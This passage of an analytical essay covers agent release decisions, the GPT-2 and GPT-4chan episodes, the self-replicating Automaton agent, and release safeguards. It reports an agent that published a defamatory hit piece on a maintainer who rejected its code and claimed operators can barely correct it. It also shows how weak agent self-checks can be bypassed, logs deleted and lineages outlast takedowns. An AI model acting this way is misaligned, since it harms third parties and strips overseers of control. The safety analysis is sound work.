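To bring the group's risk back to 0.16, each of the ten developers must require a higher estimate, T, before publishing. Solving Φ(T + 1)^10 = 0.84 gives Φ(T + 1) of about 0.983, so T + 1 = 2.12 and T is about 1.1.

| Developers | Chance that at least one publishes if each requires an estimate above 0 | Estimate each must require to bring the risk back to 0.16 |
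|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 1.9 |

One unit here is the typical size of an error in these estimates, so a developer in a group of ten should publish only if the agent's estimated net benefit is larger than that. The required estimate rises slowly as the group grows, so a rough guess at the number of rivals is enough.

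These thresholds are for one particular bad release. Bostrom and colleagues also calculated the threshold that gives the best average result when the true value could be good or bad and again follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

### Ways to lift the curse

Developers in this situation could talk to each other. If they share what they know, they may come to agree, and the average of ten independent estimates is far more reliable than the highest one. But a developer may not know who else is working on the same idea, and explaining a dangerous idea to strangers can amount to publishing it.

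A developer who can't consult anyone can still set a higher threshold for release. One person's decision to publish changes the outcome only if everybody else holds back, so the developer should ask whether the release would still look good after learning that all the others had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out the full calculation this requires, but a developer who finds that an obvious and powerful idea has no public version can at least consider that others may have had it and kept quiet.

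The remaining remedy is for developers to follow a law or custom, or to let one member of the group decide for everyone. Even if that member were chosen arbitrarily, such as by height, the risk for ten developers would fall to that of one. A majority vote can reduce the risk further. If five developers vote on the agent in the example, the chance that at least three wrongly vote to publish it is about 3%, compared with a 58% chance that at least one would publish it if each decided alone. American microbiologists made a group decision of this kind in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on guidelines.

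Independent developers have no conference at which to vote on a release, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer imagine such a vote and publish only if most of the people able to publish would be in favour. They also ask whether the vote should include everyone affected. For agents it probably should, because people who build agents in their spare time are likely to be more enthusiastic about them than the people whose websites and inboxes the agents will access.

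### Objections to the model

Developers' errors are correlated because they read the same discussions, use the same models and copy each other's code. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that at least one of ten publishes the bad agent falls from 0.82 to about 0.54. If they all make exactly the same error, ten developers are no more likely to publish it than one. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they can also bias every developer in the same direction. If every developer overrates agents by one unit, each has a 50% chance of publishing the bad agent, and a vote would not correct this.

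Extra caution can also keep good agents from being released, and how often this happens depends on how many developers can actually publish. If ten developers independently judge a good agent, with a true value of +1, and each requires an estimate of 1.1 before publishing, at least one will almost certainly publish it. But if only one developer can publish and wrongly assumes that there are nine others, the same threshold reduces the chance of publication from 84% to 45%. Developers who make this mistake are unlikely to find out, because nobody complains about a useful agent that was never released.

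The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can block a release. If ten reviewers each have a veto, there is an 82% chance that at least one will be too pessimistic about a good agent with a value of +1 and block it. A project with many cautious maintainers can therefore err as badly as a crowd of independent developers, but in the opposite direction.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that history seems to favour people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may well look that way, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have cancelled out the curse in the past. Developers of agents face little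 such pressure. GitHub users reward publication with stars, and Steinberger's project led to a job at OpenAI, while a developer who quietly deletes a risky program gets nothing. Advice to be careful is therefore less likely than usual to make this group too timid.

The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A developer who wants attention will publish at a lower estimate than one who doesn't, which makes the problem worse than the table suggests.

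### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Many developers answer all this by saying that their decision makes no difference. One way to test that claim is to compare what would happen with and without the release. The difference is the release's counterfactual uplift, which depends on what the developer is adding.

A first release mainly changes the timing. Suppose that misuse of the agent does *h* worth of harm a month, legitimate use does *b* worth of good, and somebody else would publish an equivalent in *m* months. Publishing now adds

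m × (b − h).

If *m* is small, the decision matters less. But a small *m* can't turn a harmful release into a good one, because a rival's version would have brought the benefits as well as the harm. Developers who argue that a rival would release anyway tend to apply the argument only to the harm.

A better version of the argument is that the rival's agent would be more dangerous. A developer who publishes first with a sandbox switched on may attract users and contributors who would otherwise have gone to a careless project. This can justify a release if ordinary operators are the main worry. Releasing first does much less to protect against malicious operators, who can choose whichever version suits them or remove the sandbox.

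Publishing a copy of a program that is already public usually adds almost no risk. It adds more if the original might be taken down, because the copy would keep the program available. Making an existing program easier to use can add more risk than the original release did, because it reaches people who could never have got the first version to run. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) cites an app for making fake videos and a simple tool for flooding websites with traffic, both of which let unskilled people do harm. A one-click installer for an attack agent would do the same, even if the agent's code had been public for a year.

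Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, say researchers should disregard other people's publications when deciding whether to publish, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule when developers are only predicting that others will publish. If ten developers each publish because they expect the other nine to do so, all ten can be right about the others and still produce a result that none of them wanted. The rule is harder to defend for code that is already available everywhere, because one more person withholding it protects nobody. At most, withholding it can help establish a habit of restraint for a later case that matters more.

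### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe also give a way to estimate who benefits from a publication. For attackers, they ask whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply what they read but not to discover it themselves. A scientific insight helps people near the top of this range. Code helps those lower down, because experts could rebuild it from a description, and trained weights help those who can't pay for the training. Litchfield estimated that his code saved the Slammer worm's author twenty minutes, which would put that author above the zone. An agent harness with a good installer extends the zone to much less skilled people.

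For defenders, it matters whether a remedy exists and whether it can spread. When software has a flaw, the vendor can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building. Locksmiths accused the researcher, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible.

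Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fakes helps only partly. Research on Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

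The conclusion rests on argument and examples, not measurements, and it deliberately leaves out benefits unrelated to security, which are most of the benefits of a general-purpose agent. The framework is still useful because it separates agents that people tend to lump together. Defenders can install patches against an agent that breaks into servers through known flaws, but they have no patch to install against one that sends personal attacks to volunteers, as one OpenClaw agent did to the matplotlib maintainer.

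Shevlane and Dafoe also extend the analysis to accidents, such as the Morris worm. If the danger comes from a fault in the program, the developer can fix it before anyone has a copy, an advantage that defenders against deliberate misuse lack.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and said it would not immediately publish the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Instead it released four sizes over nine months, an approach it called staged release. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers set in training), came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between stages OpenAI studied how people used the smaller models, gave four research institutions access to larger ones under legal agreements,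 and worked on detecting text the models had generated.

According to Solaiman and colleagues, the monitoring found people on public forums discussing misuse, but no sign that they were writing code for it. Those who discussed it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion, which Solaiman and colleagues attribute to press coverage of the announcement, had died down by mid-May. This is an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to something makes people more likely to misuse it, even if they learn nothing they couldn't already have found. By explaining why the model was too dangerous to publish, OpenAI had publicized ways to misuse it. The monitoring could not cover private groups or governments, so it is good evidence only about amateurs.

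A developer who withholds an agent can reduce the risk of encouraging imitators by not advertising how dangerous it is. Critics who warn about harmful models can also encourage imitators. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, published a warning about one such model in 2022 only after considering whether the article would do so.

Staged release works only while the later stages stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A lone developer has fewer people who could leak the code, but no partners to test it. The developer of an agent could still release a version that asks for approval before each action, spend a few weeks watching what goes wrong, and add unattended operation or self-modification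 later. This is worth doing only if the developer decides in advance what would stop the next stage. Staging also won't delay anyone who can write the missing feature themselves.

### Two student replications

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich when he set out to copy the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated the project took about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of his own money. Google gave him the computing power, the expensive part, for free through a research programme. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He thought releasing it might push people to deal with online misinformation.

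Staff at OpenAI talked with Leahy for an hour without changing his mind, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, persuaded him. Leahy still thought most of his original arguments were right. But he came to believe that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. Within a week of his announcement, he said he would not publish.

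By then he knew that his model was poor. At first this made him more inclined to publish it, since most of the danger was gone, but he withheld it as a largely symbolic gesture of cooperation. *Addendum* gives its scores on three standard tests of text prediction as 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, against 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for GPT-2 (lower is better). He thought it was probably worse at generating text than even the smallest model OpenAI had released, and blamed mistakes in his training set-up and evaluation. Withholding it therefore prevented little or no misuse, although he suspected that someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

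His case is better evidence about how to decide. He named a date and asked for objections, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and it took a few weeks. His case also shows how wrong a developer can be about a program's power. He announced that he would publish a full copy of GPT-2 before properly checking whether he had one.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published one. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that if two students with no experience in language modelling could build the model, many others could too, and that researchers needed such models to detect generated text. They put the computing cost at about $50,000, though Google had provided the computing free,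 as it had for Leahy. They had tried several times to ask OpenAI about technical details, without success.

This looks like the pattern the curse predicts, with several groups holding back and one going ahead. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, when it published its own full model, so the Brown students may have been right to release theirs. Their release made a full-size model available less than three months sooner. It also weakened the case for waiting, and some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made OpenAI's restraint pointless.

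The students' claim about how easy it was holds up less well. Leahy had more computing power than OpenAI and still failed, and both projects depended on one company's generosity. The entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, is worded more carefully, describing the Brown project as evidence of what a bad actor "with sufficient technical skill and compute resources" could have done. Such barriers do fall, however. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, put the cost of training a model in GPT-2's class at around $20. Waiting could only give people more time, and its value depended on how they used it.

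### GPT-4chan

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, further trained one of them, GPT-J, on posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board known for racism and other hate speech. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, put the training data at 134.5 million posts. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on the board without disclosing that they were bots. According to The Next Web, they wrote over 15,000 posts on the first day, more than a tenth of the board's total. They had written over 30,000 by the time he stopped.

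In June he released a video about the experiment, the trained model, and code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, records his reasons. He said that the model could be useful for research and had scored better than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. He also said that nobody had shown him any actual harm, or any likely harm that people couldn't already do with GPT-2 or GPT-J. He called the posting a prank, and said that bots and foul language were normal on that board.

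The score was weak support because, as The Gradient points out, all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so a model could improve by becoming more random. The base model and the 4chan data were both public, and Kilcher had not helped with the hardest part of running such a bot on most websites, which is getting past their defences. But the release provided uplift by making the technology easier to use, because somebody who could write a simple bot but knew nothing about training models now had the part they lacked. The Gradient adds that the publicity made the method easy to find with a web search, so the release was also an attention hazard.

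People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, disabled access, and several users posted copies elsewhere. No one has traced particular abuse to these downloads. The lack of a known victim within days was little evidence that the release had caused no harm, since hateful messages aren't labeled with the model that generated them.

Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning Kilcher. They objected mainly to the deceptive posting and accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but he told Analytics India Magazine (*Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*) that a letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He had a point, because a public condemnation comes too late to affect the release and may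 lead other developers to avoid people who could advise them.

Other researchers had trained models to produce hate speech in order to improve detectors. They published their methods and data without releasing the models. Kilcher could have done the same, or sent the model to researchers who emailed him, as he offered to do with the records of the bots' conversations. He had contacted Hugging Face beforehand to discuss the release, but its feature for restricting access wasn't ready. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said afterwards that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. The project had already taken about three months, and a few more weeks would have been a minor delay.

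## Control after release

When Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, people who already had the model kept it. Agent developers face the same limit from the day they publish, but they keep some control. They still decide what goes into the next official version of the code, as Peter Steinberger does for OpenClaw. Controlling a running copy is harder because the developer must be able to stop it or change what it does, and Steinberger can't switch off other people's agents. If a copy can start others, controlling its descendants requires being able to reach every one of them.

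### What a developer can still do

A developer who discovers that a published agent is dangerous has four main options. How far these options reach depends partly on forks, which are separate versions of a project that other people maintain.

| Action | Copies it affects | What puts a copy out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an update | Those that install official versions | A fork, or an agent that has rewritten the affected code |
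| Revoke a key | Those that use a service the developer runs or pays for | Another host, or a model on the operator's own computer |
| Publish a warning | Those whose operators follow the project | A fork under another name, or an operator who isn't paying attention |
| Withdraw the repository | None that already exist | Any earlier download or fork |

Revoking an access key is the fastest way to stop a released agent, but few independent developers control one. OpenClaw's operators supply their own passwords and model provider accounts. A provider can close an operator's account, but the operator can then switch to another provider or to a downloaded model.

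Self-replication weakens all four options. An operator may update the original agent without knowing that the agent has started three copies of itself on other servers, each running the old version. A warning has the same problem, since nobody is reading the project's announcements on behalf of those copies.

A developer could keep more control by designing every copy to stop unless a central server authorizes it to continue. But anyone who broke into that server would then control every copy. All the agents would also stop if the developer lost interest and let the server go offline. For a hobby project, it is probably safer to notify operators of updates and let them install the updates themselves.

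Some developers give up control on purpose. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) mentions an agent called tee_hee_he, which generated the passwords for its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet inside a sealed area of an Intel processor. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but the design included a timed release so that people could recover the passwords later. Developers can therefore choose to make an agent independent for a fixed period.

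### Automaton's safeguards

Sigil Wen released Automaton in February 2026 under the name Conway Research. The person who starts an automaton gives it a name, a first instruction and their own wallet address. The program then creates its own Ethereum wallet, uses it to get access to computing services, and begins to work. It has a command line, and it can register web domains, offer services online and pay its bills in cryptocurrency. If it does well, it can rent another server, fund a new wallet, and start a copy of itself with a first instruction it has written.

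In the documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton*, Wen complains that the most intelligent systems ever built can't buy a $5 server. He thinks an agent that covers its own costs could keep working without a human sponsor, and that having to earn money will keep it useful: "The only path to survival is honest work that others voluntarily pay for." As its balance falls, an automaton switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. When the balance is close to zero, it looks for "any path to revenue", and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

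Wen included six safeguards. Like Steinberger, he chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone edit the source, so a review of the safeguards should consider operators who change the code as well as agents that misbehave.

Under the three written laws, the agent must never harm people, must earn money only through honest work, and must never deceive anyone about what it is. The law against harm overrides everything else, including the agent's survival. Each automaton passes the laws on to its copies. But like the rules in OpenClaw's text files, the laws are only advice to the model, and if an operator replaces them before the first run, the copies will inherit the replacements. The third law also includes the sentence "Obedience to strangers is not a virtue." This is sensible protection against hidden instructions, but it could make the agent less likely to respond when a stranger it is bothering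 asks it to stop.

An automaton can rewrite its program while running, but Conway Research states that it can't modify the protected files, which contain the laws. The strength of this protection depends on what enforces it. A check in the agent's file-editing tool wouldn't stop a shell command from writing to the same file, whereas a lock held by an account the agent can't use would block both kinds of edit. Neither would stop an operator, who can edit the files directly.

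The audit log records every change the agent makes to itself, and a version history lets the creator restore earlier code. Both are in a folder on the agent's own machine, which the operator can delete. Such a log therefore helps with honest mistakes but is poor evidence after deliberate misuse. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, found a similar weakness in OpenClaw in March, when a compromised agent could overwrite or delete its own logs.

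Rate limits cap how often the agent can change itself, which gives the creator time to notice a run of bad edits. They don't prevent an individual bad edit, which might remove the limit itself. An operator can also remove the limit by changing a number.

Lineage records show which automaton started which. Each automaton also registers an identity on a public blockchain. An operator can delete the registration step before starting the automaton, but can't erase the entry once it has been made. The entry identifies a wallet, not a person. Even complete lineage records would only help someone find an automaton's descendants, and stopping them would still require the cooperation of whoever hosts them.

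Stopping when the money runs out is the strongest of the six because the agent doesn't have to enforce it. Even if an operator edits the program to ignore an empty balance, the hosting company will shut off the server for nonpayment. But the operator can top up the balance, or run everything at home on a downloaded model and pay only for electricity. The rule also stops only agents that fail to earn money, so it would not stop one that supports itself through fraud.

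Wen's most effective control, which he doesn't list among his safeguards, is over hosting. By default, automatons rent their servers and models from his service, Conway Cloud, so he can refuse to serve one no matter how its operator has changed the code. He has this power as the host, not as the author, and he loses it when somebody adapts the program to use other hosts. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a system that already pays in Bitcoin for servers from an outside marketplace and runs its copies there.

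### "Feedback distance" and the market

Wen announced Automaton on X as the beginning of "Web 4.0". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain on which the agents keep their money, replied on 19 February, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, roughly how far an AI can go before people's reactions change what it does. He wrote that for now this produces "slop" instead of solutions to people's problems, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity. He thought people should choose a direction for AI rather than speed it up further.

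Better models will weaken the complaint about slop but make the concern about danger more serious, because a capable agent can do more before anyone reacts.

Wen's design does include feedback, since customers who dislike the agent's work stop paying and the agent runs out of money. The disagreement is about whether that is enough. Payment reflects only the views of customers. People who receive an automaton's spam can't lower its balance, and victims of a fraud pay willingly until they discover it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, warn that an agent adjusting its methods to maximise revenue may drift into illegal work if that pays better, even if its developer never intended it. Wen's laws forbid this, but an automaton that has almost run out of money has a strong incentive to break them.

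EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* adds that supposedly sovereign agents still depend on central companies for their models and servers, even if they have a wallet. This dependence is a good argument against Wen's description of his agents. It is also reassuring, because each of those companies could refuse to serve an agent that causes trouble.

It is unclear whether any automaton has supported itself for long. Conway Research's documentation gives no earnings, survival times or numbers of descendants. Wen wrote that he was buying more servers to house automatons, which suggests that people were starting them. The agents may not have been covering their costs, however, because a creator can add money with one command. SourcePulse's *automaton* listed 4,524 GitHub stars for the project three months after it began, a small fraction of OpenClaw's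 total.

In April, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that any agent could support itself for long under realistic conditions. An agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and another system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, the blogging agent would spend about $168 a week and have about $32 left for everything else. Its output also seems to fit what Buterin meant by slop.

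If agents do become profitable, hosts will have to shut copies down faster than new ones appear. Qu and colleagues express the condition for a lineage to persist as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where the two rates are how often copies start new copies and how often somebody shuts them down. Even then, a small lineage may die out by chance. If each copy independently starts another at a steady rate λ and meets its end at a lower rate μ, a lineage of *n* copies eventually dies out with probability (μ/λ)^n. Suppose λ is 0.5 a month and μ is 0.3. A single copy's lineage then has a 60% chance of dying out, but with ten copies the chance is only 0.6%. A host that acts on the first complaint has much better odds than one that waits for several.

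Qu and colleagues point out that a developer can also stop a whole lineage by withdrawing its funds, if all the copies share one wallet. They expect developers to choose shared wallets at first, because developers will want a share of the income. Wen gave each copy its own wallet, and so gave up the simplest way to control descendants.

He also removed an obstacle to replication, because Conway Cloud requires no human account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, reported that earlier models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside servers but had particular trouble with identity checks. The survey described complete replication on outside servers as out of reach, but by October stronger models were completing every step in Anthropic's simplified tests. Developers can therefore no longer count on a model's incompetence to limit its spread.

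### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent that attacked matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 had no business model and no known descendants, but it was just as hard for anyone except its operator to control. Shambaugh described the case in a series of posts that begins with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month, had received so many poor contributions from AI tools that its maintainers required a human who could show that they understood any new code. When the agent, MJ Rathbun, submitted a change, Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

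The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published a 1,100-word article about him. The article accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, attributed his decision to insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". Shambaugh answered publicly the same week. He was unusually well prepared, because he knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. *No One to Blame* (2026) notes that these appeared mainly where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than Shambaugh's account.

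Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public GitHub data. In a later post on The Shamblog, he reported that it had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and had published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running unattended, but a person could still have sent one message asking for the article.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. They had told the agent to set up scheduled tasks for finding projects, writing code and submitting changes. Their messages were mostly short, such as "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want." They said they had neither requested the article nor read it before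 publication. When the agent reported negative reactions, they told it to act more professionally, and they left it running for another six days.

Shambaugh believed the article was unplanned. The operator had an obvious interest in people believing this, and nobody can fully check it. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server when shutting the agent down.

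The operator published the agent's SOUL.md, the file of standing instructions that an OpenClaw agent can edit. In plain English, the file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It contained no tricks for getting around a model's safety training. It ended by inviting the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. The operator could not say which version of the model had added or changed some of these lines, and guessed that the file had gradually changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ge describes the usual sections of a SOUL.md as Core Truths, Boundaries and Vibe. Rathbun's file had no section on boundaries. It only told the agent not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and then said "Everything else is fair game."

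### Dividing the responsibility

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that blame for an agent's actions can be hard to assign because many parts contribute to them. If a user asks an agent to "organize project materials and send an update" and it sends confidential files to the wrong group, the cause may be the vague request, the model's plan, a plugin or the settings. Blame is easier to divide in the Rathbun case under the principle from dri.es that people answer for the choices they controlled.

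The operator had the most control over the agent. They gave it its accounts and schedule, chose not to read what it published, and kept it running after the harm was public. They also rotated between models from several companies, so no provider saw everything the agent was doing. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, and eventually did, although the agent argued in a comment posted from its account that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.

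Steinberger had no say in the agent's goals and could not stop it, but he designed software that lets an agent rewrite its standing instructions and publish without asking. *No One to Blame* attributes the agent's human-sounding identity to OpenClaw's default configuration rather than to deliberate disguise by the operator. Steinberger bears some responsibility because he could have chosen other defaults, but less than the operator, who could have changed them back.

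The model providers' share of responsibility is harder to judge without knowing which model wrote the article. Some company or group trained a model that wrote a personal attack on a named volunteer under fairly ordinary instructions, and better training might have prevented that. The agent rotated between models, so each provider saw less of its activity. If the model that wrote the article ran on the operator's own computer, its maker could not have seen any of that activity.

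The instructions in the text file helped cause the attack. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", they are directly responsible for it. If the agent added the line, the operator is responsible for letting it edit the file and not tracking the changes. OpenClaw could have made the changes easier to track by showing the operator every edit and requiring them to accept it.

Shambaugh thought that whether the operator had ordered the attack mattered less than people assumed. Either a person had a cheap, untraceable tool for harassment, or software had attacked someone who got in its way. The difference matters more to a developer, because safeguards inside an agent can prevent an unplanned attack but will hardly slow down an operator who wants one.

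### Safeguards to ship with an agent

Both cases suggest precautions that a developer can include in a release. Each has drawbacks, and an operator can remove any of them, though some take more effort to remove than others.

| Safeguard | Main cost | How an operator removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive defaults | More set-up before the agent is useful | Changes the settings |
| Isolation | The agent can't reach some files and programs | Runs the agent directly on the computer |
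| Spending and time limits | Long jobs stop unfinished | Raises the limits |
| Approval for irreversible acts | Delay, and careless approvals | Changes a setting or hands over a password |
| Identifying the operator | Loss of privacy | Enters false details |
| Logs on another machine | Storage, and a second copy of private data | Stops sending new entries |
| A tested stop command | Testing before every release | Edits the code |
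| Replication off or absent | No automatic way to add capacity | Switches it on, or writes the feature |

Restrictive defaults matter most because few people change them, as ClawWorm reports about OpenClaw's sandbox. Dania Durnas of the security company Aikido, whom Shambaugh quotes, thinks making such agents safe is a lost cause because OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous". That is true of some uses, but an agent that fixes bugs doesn't need permission to publish essays, and an operator who wants essays can grant that permission.

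Isolation mainly protects the operator. Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept it away from its operator's personal files but did not protect Shambaugh. To protect third parties, a developer also has to restrict which websites the agent can write to.

A spending limit should be set with the company that takes the payment, and a time limit in the system that hosts the agent, since the agent might edit a limit in its own code. A 24-hour limit would not have prevented Rathbun's article, which came after eight hours, but it would have cut short the 59-hour session and made the operator decide each day whether to restart the agent. The limit will also inconvenience people running legitimate long jobs, who will find that their agent stopped overnight.

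If the agent had needed approval for irreversible acts, a person would have been shown the article before it was published. The acts worth covering are publishing, emailing strangers, spending money and permanently deleting files. A harness that checks only for calls to a "publish" tool will miss an agent that publishes through the command line, so it is safer to keep the publishing password in a separate program that publishes only after a person approves. An operator who tells an agent to respond how it wants may approve everything without reading it, but will still have authorised the post.

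Automatic checks can reduce interruptions. Ge tested models that judge whether an agent's proposed action fits the task it was given. They caught 93% to 98.5% of the malicious actions caused by hidden instructions or poisoned documents, and the full set of protections typically took about a second. The main difficulty is false alarms. If one action in a hundred is malicious, only 22.7% of the actions blocked by the best judge that runs on the operator's own computer would be attacks. The tests also did not include attackers who adapted to the judge. Such a check might well have allowed Rathbun's article, because blogging was part of the agent's job.

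Identification addresses the problem Shambaugh found most serious, which was the lack of anyone to hold accountable. He contrasted his own case with that of Ars Technica, a news site whose reporter used AI that fabricated quotations from him. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised, and the site corrected the record. Nobody could put similar pressure on Rathbun's operator, who remained unidentifiable for over a week. A developer can have the agent label itself as an AI and refuse to post publicly until the operator has entered a contact address. Operators have some reason to fear an online mob, so the address could be pseudonymous. Even a pseudonymous address would have let Shambaugh ask the operator to stop the agent, though a dishonest operator will enter a false one.

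The Rathbun case also shows why logs should be kept on another machine. Shambaugh could establish the 59 hours of activity because GitHub held the records. He also asked for the history of the agent's SOUL.md, which might have shown who wrote each line, but the operator controlled it. A log in a separate account that the agent can add to but not edit will survive a misbehaving agent, but the operator can still delete it. The log will also contain passwords and private messages unless the developer filters them out.

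A stop command needs testing because ending an agent's main program may not cancel the scheduled tasks that restart it, and it won't log the agent out of websites or stop copies on other servers. The developer should start an agent, give it scheduled work, issue the command and check an hour later that nothing has happened since. If the agent can replicate, the test must also include a copy made by one of its copies.

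Leaving replication out is better than shipping it switched off, because adding a feature takes more work than changing a setting. That difference is shrinking because a coding agent can write the feature for an operator. Most users lose little either way, since they can install a second copy by hand.

Removable safeguards won't stop people who are determined to do harm, but they can prevent accidents by careless operators, as Rathbun's appears to have been. Suppose 10,000 people run an agent, ten of them intend harm and remove the safeguards, and 5% of the others also switch them off. About 9,500 people still have protection against accidents. An operator who turns a safeguard off is also making a decision that others can hold them responsible for, which is fairer than leaving them to discover a danger they never knew about. Removable safeguards are pointless, however, for an agent whose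 main danger is deliberate misuse.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, four Hugging Face researchers argue that no set of safeguards is enough for some agents (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper ranks systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths the developer wrote, then chooses tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

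"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that developers can limit agents at lower levels of autonomy by deciding which functions exist, but an agent that writes its own functions can do things its developer never foresaw, possibly including overriding human control. The paper reviews product descriptions, surveys, news reports and research, and sorts the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values such as privacy, efficiency and safety. It finds that some benefits grow with autonomy, but so do the risks to privacy, security and safety. It finds no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, and concludes that developers should stop at semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

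In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. This example strongly supports human checks before a catastrophic and irreversible act. It is much weaker support for human checks on an agent doing a low-risk task, such as writing a program to rename photos.

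Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that fully autonomous systems could help people understand intelligence or compensate for human irrationality, and that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be autonomous, could help with hunger and climate change. They answer that even such a system should remain under some human control. This answer is persuasive, if limited, since none of those benefits obviously requires a system that nobody can stop.

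The definition is the argument's weak point, because an agent can write and run any code inside a virtual machine without being able to change the machine's outer limits. The Toronto worm, for example, deleted its own check but stayed inside the test network. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, a shorter version of the argument that Hugging Face published in January 2025, wrongly infers that agents able to write and run code beyond options the developer controls will be able to override all human control. Read broadly, the definition also covers most coding agents, whose users would dispute the claim that they have no clear benefit. The review behind the argument collected claims about risks and did not measure how often harm occurred at each level.

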